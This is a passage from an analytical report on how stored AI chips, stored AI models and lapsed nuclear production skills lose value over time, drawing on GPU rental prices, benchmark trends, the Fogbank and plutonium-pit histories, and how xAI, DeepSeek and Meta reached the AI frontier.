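Nvidia's other defence was that old chips can be resold. A chip that no longer suits frontier training can move to inference, and later to scientific computing or other less demanding work. In his December post, Kshirsagar accepted this reasoning but thought the resale market was too small. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, far more than the buyers of used chips could absorb, and it was releasing a better generation every 12 to 18 months. Anyone buying a used H100 also needed power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, and the companies that had these were largely the same ones that would be selling.

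Kshirsagar took rental prices as confirmation. The price of renting an H100 had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.50, and on 17 December 2025 Silicon Data put it at $2.10, with the A100 at $1.35. He expected that old chips would still have buyers, but not at prices that would justify a useful life of five or six years.

H100 rental prices had already begun to rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. AI agents, which can work through long tasks with little supervision, had greatly increased demand for inference. More expensive memory chips had also raised the cost of new servers, so some operators delayed or abandoned new capacity. Short-term rentals of every type of GPU had sold out. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had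 agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed contracts running until 2028.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also arranges GPU rentals, so it has an interest in a lively market, but not all of its figures show a boom. The price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows a broader H100 index falling from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then at $2.80 in March 2026. That index gives extra weight to the biggest cloud companies. Cloud providers often leave their posted prices unchanged for long periods, which may be why the index doesn't show the rise in contract prices.

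Rents rose again in late summer. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the rent for an H100, then a four-year-old chip, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September, based on figures from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time. 정 attributed the rise to customers who could not get enough of the newer chips. Measures of rent often differ in this market. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that mid-October transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53.

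Even older chips remained in service. The chief executive of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and Google has claimed to have eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, running at full capacity. Both companies benefit from such claims, and Goedecke notes that Amazon might have had a large stock of unused A100s to swap in. A contract is better evidence, because a customer has committed money. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported that a formal resale market opened in July, though this does not show how much anyone will trade there.

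Old chips have lasted partly because software has improved. Ma reports an estimate by the research firm Alpine Macro that newer software makes an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. The firm also argued that a larger number of old chips can often do the same inference work as fewer new ones. Ornn, which sells data on GPU prices, adds in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that open-weight models support demand for older GPUs, since anyone can run the models on whatever hardware is available. A state with a reserve could likewise run them on its own old chips.

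### Rents after the autumn market falls

AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and GPU rental prices started to fall too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus after years in which sellers had assumed demand was insatiable. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* thought some start-ups had committed to more capacity than they could use.

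*SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, from the Chinese news feed SpaceX资讯 (2026), relays details from a SemiAnalysis report to clients. According to the report, SpaceX had cut its rental price for small groups of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers were paying. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price.

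The same story gives Ornn's late November prices and the percentages by which they had fallen from their autumn highs. The table lists them beside the early September prices that 정 reported. The peak prices are calculated from these percentages.

| GPU | 7 September | Autumn peak | Late November | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | about $7.80 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $6.75 | about $9.90 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
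| B300 | not reported | about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |

Even after the fall, the H200 cost 43% more to rent than in early September, and the B200 34% more. SpaceX's discounted offer for the H200s was also above the September price. The price of the B300, the newest of the three chips, fell the most, which is the opposite of what obsolescence would cause. A better explanation is that customers had been paying extra to get any chips at all and no longer needed to. These figures end in November, so they cannot show where prices will settle, and SpaceX expects a large delivery of next-generation chips in 2027.

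### What rents measure

A chip's rent depends on how useful the chip is and how many others are available. In 2026 scarcity raised the rent of a four-year-old H100, although its speed had not changed. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents had risen over the year while the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge, had plunged. He attributed the cheaper tokens to open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. An analyst who valued a reserve of chips using only one of these prices would misjudge half of the market.

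Comparing rents for two generations on the same day removes some of the effect of scarcity, because a general shortage raises both. In December 2025 an A100 rented for 64% as much as an H100. In September 2026 an H100 rented for 49% as much as a B200. Nvidia's generations were a little over two years apart, so a chip's rent relative to the newest one has been halving every two to four years. This rate agrees fairly well with Cao and colleagues' measurements of electricity use, which implied two to five halvings over seven years. It is much slower than Silicon Data's 25-fold efficiency gap would suggest, probably because that figure comes from workloads that suit Blackwell especially well. The comparison still overstates the value of old chips somewhat, since some customers rented H100s only because they could not find anything newer.

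A state does not need to profit from a reserve of chips. At the electricity cost estimated above, powering 10,000 H100s would cost about $15 million a year if they ran continuously, and much less if they stood idle. A ministry that needed them in an emergency would pay that whatever the market rent was. Rents could even fall while the reserve kept or gained value to the state. If states agreed to stop large training runs, demand for chips and their rents might collapse, but a stored H100 would do as much work as before. An export ban could make the same chip extremely valuable to a country with no other supply.

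"A few years" is about right for how long AI chips are used in frontier training, where the median is 3.9 years from release, but it is too short for how long customers pay to use them. The A100 is six years old and still has customers, Google reports eight years of use for some of its TPUs, and nobody has yet seen a modern AI chip go out of paid use on a large scale. Accounting lives of four to six years fall between the two, but they are company forecasts, so they don't establish how long chips stay useful.

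A government that wanted to keep its reserve fit for frontier training would have to replace the chips about every four years. For 10,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, this would cost $75 million a year, excluding servers and buildings. The number of chips would also have to grow with the world's total compute.

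## Capability measurements: how soon AI models fall behind

A few per cent of AI chips fail each year, but the weights that run on them do not wear out. A computer can check a stored copy against the original bit by bit, and spare copies cost almost nothing. A stored model therefore loses value only because of changes outside it.

### What changes around a stored model

Of the capability measurements, a model's rank changes fastest. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, GPT-4 held the record for almost a year from March 2023, while OpenAI's o1 held it for 104 days from December 2024. New models beat the record twelve times between September 2024 and June 2026, or once every 53 days on average, according to Epoch AI's list of record-holders.

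A model's knowledge stops when its training data end. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with a cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so it was two months out of date at launch. Users can fill in missing facts by giving the model newer documents, and Opus 5 can take in up to a million tokens at once. Skills are harder to supply this way. A model that was not trained on a new programming language will probably write it badly even when given the manual.

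Models also have to work with the software around them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it advised customers to review their old instructions because many were too prescriptive for the new model. A state that revived a stored model would have the opposite problem, since newer software would be designed for newer models. Archiving the model with the programs, drivers and instructions that worked with it would keep the old system running, but engineers would still have to connect that system to everything built since.

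A stored AI system becomes less secure as attackers obtain better models. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An old AI system that no longer receives fixes would be an easier target. If the stored model is open-weight, attackers can also download a copy and practise on it for as long as they like.

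### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too highly for the test to separate them. Its index therefore combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. If several models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch can then compare a 2026 model that took only the new test with a 2023 model that took only the old one.

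Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores, and gives a range of plausible values for each. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between values on it are meaningful.

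The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year. How much a 14-point gain raises a model's score depends on the test. Epoch gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. By the formula, a model at that level would score 50% on both, while a model 14 points higher would score 95% on ARC-AGI and 75% on WeirdML.

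In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. The trend had pointed to 168 by then, and 174 was the top of the 90% prediction interval, which began at 164. Some of the excess probably comes from a change of method. Epoch AI calculated the trend from September data, and it switched to its present statistical model on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the previous record-holder 166, but Epoch's November figure for the same model was 169. If the change also added three points to Fable 5.2's score, the model would have scored about 171 on the old scale, which is still above the trend.

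### A worked example: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures the share of paid freelance projects that an AI agent can complete in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and count the projects on which the AI did at least as well (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

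| Agent | Date of release | Projects completed | Relative to Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's launch | by October 2025 | 2.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6.3% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 8.3% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 100% |

If a state had stored the best agent of October 2025, the agent could still complete 2.5% of the projects, so it would have lost nothing by the fixed standard. Relative to the frontier, its capability would have fallen to about a sixteenth in thirteen months, or four halvings. Fable 5, if stored in June, would have lost ground at nearly the same pace, halving every three and a half months. Chips lose value much more slowly, with their rent relative to the newest generation halving every two to four years.

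This pace cannot last, because even an agent that completed every project would complete only 2.4 times as many as Fable 5.2. Some agents also had advantages besides better weights. The Center for AI Safety tested the three middle models with stronger scaffolding, the software that gives an agent its tools and organises its work, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, which uses more computation. A state could therefore recover part of the loss without any training, by writing better scaffolding for its stored model and letting it work for longer.

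### How far downloadable models lag

A state with no AI programme of its own can limit how far it falls behind by downloading newer models as companies publish them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

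Other general measures give similar figures. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. (At 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to rise 8 points, but it rose faster than usual that winter and spring.) Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

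The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier proprietary models and found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that one of those two models, GLM-5.2, probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

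Some of these lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared nine benchmarks with public questions to eight with secret questions. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the secret ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions can leak into training data. Half a year is therefore a safer planning figure than three months. That figure covers only released models, and a developer may be using something better internally.

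### If companies stop publishing

A state that relies on downloading open-weight models depends on others to keep releasing them. In the timeline of important open-weight releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), every entry from February to August 2026 comes from one of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Ergo shows that American companies still publish strong models too, but governments could restrict these releases. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Companies may also stop releasing models for commercial reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

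If publication stopped while proprietary models kept improving, the state would be left with the last model it had downloaded and would fall behind as fast as the frontier advanced. Starting 8 points behind, it would be 36 points behind after two years at the present rate. Some uses would fail long before others. If the frontier model scored 95% on a benchmark, the formula gives the stored model about 1% if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, and about half if it is as shallow as WeirdML.

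Published weights also do not give a state the means to build a successor. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A state can run such a model and adapt it with further training, but it would need its own data, methods and people to make a new one. Even open developers may find progress harder without leading proprietary models to follow, since one way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

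If everyone stopped developing more capable models, the last published model would keep its rank. Nobody knows when publication will end, so a government that wants this protection should save each important release when it appears.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

As a stored model falls in rank, it also takes less money to obtain the same capability. o1 scored 142.7 on Epoch's index in December 2024. By April 2026 Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, scored 142.4, a difference within the margin of error. Compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming graphics card. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware usually match the performance of frontier models within a year.

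In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year as new models come out. In Epoch's example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the overall average.

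Estimates of this rate vary widely with the test and score chosen. Epoch AI had earlier given a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall for one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold for another. Prices also fall when chips improve or when companies cut their profit margins to win customers. An isolated state with old chips would benefit from neither, so the 13-fold figure overstates what it could gain.

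The sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch's index. It refers to the compute needed to train a model, while the 13-fold figure refers to the price of using one. The paper estimates each model's capability from benchmark scores alone, then compares capability with training compute over time. If a newer model matches an older one with a sixth of the training compute, the saving comes from better methods. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched with about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

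The sixfold figure also depends on estimates of training compute, which developers rarely publish. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. He wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The largest training run known to Epoch, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 scored 147 on the index when it came out in July 2025, and every model that set a record in 2026 scored above 156. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, methods have improved faster than the sixfold figure suggests.

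"Algorithmic efficiency" also covers everything except the amount of training compute. It includes gains from better data and from longer reasoning when answering questions, although longer reasoning takes more compute per question. Training aimed at particular benchmarks can also raise measured capability without making a model much more useful. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a state could achieve through better training code alone.

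Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, but he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. If a state had to discover those methods itself, a shortage of chips would slow both its research and its final training run. Whether more efficient training would make up for the chips and skills lost during a pause depends on who is still doing research.

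### Real work and "good enough" uses

An index score is an imperfect guide to usefulness. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Differences between models can be much larger on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's offices, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Fable.

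Newer models still have plenty of room to outperform older ones on hard professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. The top score rose from 12% (Claude Opus 5.5) on 1 November to 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) less than four weeks later. A state using a stored model for weapons research or chip design would probably soon notice that the model was outdated.

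Much everyday work is less demanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought the new model would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most ordinary purposes and recommended it for long or difficult tasks. Kan and colleagues add that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Mozilla says that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that would take a person less than roughly eight hours.

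Translating letters and sorting applications are probably easy enough that a stored model could keep doing them if someone supplied current facts and kept the system secure. Published benchmarks are a poor guide to such uses because their designers concentrate on tasks that the newest models still fail. A government would learn more by testing its stored model every year on a fixed sample of its own paperwork.

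## Case histories: how skills and plants are lost and rebuilt

A ministry can use a stored model to process paperwork without employing anyone who knows how to train one. Training a successor takes experienced people and working plants, as does turning stored plutonium into a weapon. The history of the weapons programmes gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that nuclear skills can never disappear because the physics has been in textbooks for decades.

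### What weapons designers could not write down

Tacit knowledge is skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by doing and never fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on it. If design work stopped and the old designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". A state could build them again, but would have to reinvent much of the craft. In the version of the study in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie suggests that a gap of two generations might be long enough.

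The two sociologists held semi-structured interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Neither had a security clearance, so they asked about how designers work rather than about the weapons themselves. Designers told them that a newcomer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on the craft but gave up because it was "too dynamic". The laboratories' computer programs had up to a million lines of code, yet designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield was within 25% of it.

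These witnesses had an interest in the answer, as MacKenzie admits. Some were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that nobody can learn their craft from books is a good argument for more tests. They had also spent their careers on compact, highly refined warheads, which leave less room for error than larger, simpler weapons.

The early history partly supports them. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, first thought that three experienced physicists and a similar number of younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan had 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project.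 When the scientist in charge asked for seventy people at his design centre, officials wondered why he wanted so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

Later programmes were no quicker, according to MacKenzie's chronology:

| Country | Start of programme | First explosion or weapon | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
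| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |

If written knowledge were enough, development times should have fallen as more of it became public. But the comparison is rough, because budgets and urgency varied enormously and these countries had to produce their own fissile material, which Japan already has. The first test of every programme outside the United States also seems to have worked, which counts against the view that the skill is purely local. MacKenzie concedes this, and adds that earlier programmes have shown everyone roughly how hard the job is, that engineers can bring relevant skills from civil nuclear power and conventional arms, and that nobody can rule out an easier route to a crude bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper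 summary of the work, says that South Africa took such short cuts to some extent.

Japan has no known weapons designers, so it has no design skill to lose, and any estimate of its breakout time already has to include the time its engineers would need to learn. The related skill in its nuclear industry, which would speed up that learning, could still fade. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes lasting disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, with the erosion of tacit knowledge as one element. A latent state instead has to preserve enough of that system without the weapons work that would normally maintain it.

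### Fogbank

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76 submarine missile warhead, and had to pay to regain it. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes what happened. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. The production line closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant escaped demolition. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began refurbishing the W76 in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

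The NNSA recognised the danger at once. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile staff would practise in the pilot plant and look into a substitute. But the new plant, the first Y-12 had built in thirty years, opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant lapsed for a time when its funding went to other warheads. The agency also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found faults in the final batches. A crash programme failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

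Of the $69 million in extra costs, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant in Texas ready. The plant's share included keeping its technicians in practice while they had nothing to assemble.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, blamed bad planning and management at least as much as the lack of trained people. GAO's dates support this, since the plant opened a year late and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. But the two explanations are hard to separate. The late opening did so much harm because it used up half the time set aside for relearning the process, and a team that still remembered the process would have needed less time.

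The $69 million loss was also fairly small, about 2% of the $3.1 billion that the NNSA then expected the whole refurbishment to cost, though that estimate changed almost every year. Newer tools also sometimes let engineers work around a lost skill. By 2007, better computer models had made the substitute a realistic choice, which it had not been in 2000.

### Plutonium cores after Rocky Flats

The United States has had far more trouble recovering its ability to make plutonium cores, or pits. During the Cold War it could make more than a thousand a year. The plant that made them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, shut in 1989. In 1996 the Department of Energy chose Los Alamos to take over on a small scale, and in 2007 the laboratory finished its first core certified for use in a weapon. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reports that Los Alamos could make up to ten a year but stopped in 2012 because it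 had made as many as the country needed.

Restarting took another twelve years. Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update* dates the next certified core to 1 October 2024. In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that the laboratory had "just begun" production (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*).

The law calls for the capacity to make 80 cores a year by 2030. The NNSA planned to make 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. In 2021 the agency's acting head delayed the date to between 2032 and 2035, and an independent review of the Savannah River project suggested 2036. The commander of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, testified in 2022 that no amount of money would make up the lost time.

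GAO found that the whole capability at both sites could cost at least $18 billion to $24 billion. In October 2026 the NNSA set a budget of $23.5 billion for the main building at Savannah River alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). The total is still unknown, and as of April 2026 GAO was still waiting for an estimate of the capability's lifetime cost.

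Lost skill probably explains only part of this. The NNSA has trouble building large nuclear facilities of every kind. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost overruns on its major projects had grown from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion by June 2025, and traced them to weak management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and rising prices. Two buildings for processing uranium accounted for about 80% of the total. The cost of the larger one rose from about $4.7 billion to $7.45 billion, ENR reports, and its completion date moved from December 2025 to January 2032. A country that builds nuclear plants regularly might do better.

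The American target is also demanding. The United States wants dozens of cores a year, each good enough for a modern warhead that it will never test. A latent state that wanted a handful of simple weapons would need much less, and the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos managed that in under three years. Even so, the United States kept its plutonium, thousands of finished cores and the laboratory that had designed many of them, and it still took eighteen years after one closure and twelve after the other to produce a single certified core. Some of that time passed because nobody was in a hurry. But the country had also lost its ability to manufacture cores, even though its stock of material had lasted with little attention.

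### Tokai and Rokkasho

Japan's reprocessing plants have also had long idle periods. A state corporation began building the first one at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, in 1971, using a French design. The Carter administration objected to the plant on non-proliferation grounds, then agreed to let it start. The operators began processing spent fuel in 1977 and reached full operation in 1981. In 1997 a fire and explosion in the building that treated radioactive waste shut the plant for more than three years. By its last run in 2007, the plant had processed about 1,140 tonnes of fuel in thirty years, less than six years' work at its design rate. In 2018 Japan's nuclear regulator approved a plan to dismantle it over about seventy years, at a cost of close to a trillion yen.

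Rokkasho, in the far north of Japan's main island, was supposed to take over on a much larger scale. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), which the power companies control, started construction in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997 at a cost of 760 billion yen. The construction cost has since risen to about 3 trillion yen. In August 2024, JNFL postponed completion for the twenty-seventh time, to the financial year ending in March 2027.

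The plant has separated plutonium, though only in tests. Between 2006 and 2008 JNFL ran about 425 tonnes of spent fuel through it. The separation process, which JNFL took from the French plant at La Hague, worked reasonably well, but the furnace that seals liquid waste in glass caused problems. JNFL had scaled up a Japanese design from Tokai, and metals from the waste collected at the bottom of the larger furnace and blocked the flow. JNFL took until 2013 to solve this. By then the Fukushima disaster had led to stricter safety rules, and JNFL did not pass the regulator's main review until 2020.

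Experience may not fully carry over when equipment changes size. Many of the Japanese engineers who had run the smaller furnace were still at work, but their experience was not enough for the larger one.

Staff at an idle plant keep some skills better than others. JNFL's staff still inspect pipes, calibrate instruments and practise emergency drills, and the company has sent operators to La Hague to see a working plant. But none of this can teach them how Rokkasho itself behaves with spent fuel in it. Nobody who joined after 2008 has taken part in a full run there, and someone who was thirty during the tests is now close to fifty. If the plant starts, experienced operators will have to relearn the job while newer ones learn it for the first time.

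Japan still depends on French skill in reprocessing. In *Reference Material*, a note for a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, Matsukubo writes that Japan's power companies plan to ship about 400 tonnes of spent fuel to France for reprocessing in the late 2020s. The companies call this a research project, but Matsukubo thinks the real purpose is to make room in storage pools that are nearly full.

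Rokkasho's troubles matter less for a weapons option than they seem to, because Japan already has tonnes of separated plutonium at home. Its chemists could purify enough of it for a few bombs on a far smaller scale than a commercial plant's. The troubles are stronger evidence about whether Japan could replace or enlarge its stock than about whether it could use what it has.

### How newcomers reached the AI frontier

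No country has given up frontier AI and then gone back to it. The closest cases are companies that started late or fell behind.

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven others, most of them from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2024 the company turned an empty appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre called Colossus. By its own account it had 100,000 H100s running 122 days after work began, and it doubled the number in another 92 days. The first 100,000 would have cost around $3 billion at the $30,000 per chip given earlier. xAI raised about $12 billion in 2024. Grok 3, which it trained at Colossus, was among the strongest models available when it came out in February 2025, less than two years after the company began.

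The 122 days measure how fast xAI could assemble things that other companies had made. Nvidia supplied the chips, and Dell and Supermicro supplied the servers. The building was already standing, and mobile gas turbines provided electricity until the grid could. Starting from bare ground takes longer. At Abilene in Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, construction began in June 2024 and the first racks of Nvidia chips arrived about a year later. By then, buyers of large transformers and gas turbines were waiting years for delivery, so a state without spare electricity should probably expect the power supply to take the longest.

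DeepSeek developed more of its own skill. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in July 2023 and hired mainly recent graduates of Chinese universities. Eighteen months later, in January 2025, its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, puts the training cost at $5.6 million, using 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

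It also leaves out the head start DeepSeek got from High-Flyer, which had been building computing clusters for its trading since about 2020 and had bought some 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. Counted from those first clusters, DeepSeek's rise took closer to five years. DeepSeek is still the most useful case for a state that expects an embargo, because it had to get by with chips it already owned or could buy in a weakened form. Its engineers made up for some of the hardware gap by writing unusually efficient software. They could also read others' published research, which a chip embargo does not prevent.

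Meta is the closest example of a lapsed developer. Its Llama models had led the open-weight field, but Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and Meta postponed the release of the largest version. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. In October it cut about 600 jobs, mostly from its older AI teams. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said that it had rebuilt its training methods in nine months and could now match Llama 4 with less than a tenth of the compute. Muse Spark came close to the leading models but did not overtake them.

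| | xAI | DeepSeek | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a model near the frontier | 23 months | 18 months, or about five years with High-Flyer's work | about 10 months |
| Bought | Chips, servers, building | Chips, some before export controls | A stake in Scale AI, more chips |
| Hired with experience | Most of the founders | Few | Most of the new laboratory's leaders |
| Built or already owned | Data centre assembly, later training methods | Training methods, software, most of the staff's skill | Data centres, software, data |

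These three companies are written about because they succeeded, but others failed. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build one of the largest clusters of the time, and Microsoft hired away its founders and most of its staff nine months later. Germany's Aleph Alpha announced funding of about $500 million in 2023 and gave up competing with the largest models the following year. Money and access to chips were not enough for either company. A planner who treated ten to twenty-four months as the typical time to catch up would be counting only the companies that succeeded.

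Experienced people were also free to move, and that freedom makes a team hard to keep. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 64% of Meta's. By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left. A government that had paused frontier development would find it even harder to keep its best engineers, since they would have no frontier models to work on and could find that work abroad, unless other countries had paused too.

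### The skill in a large training run

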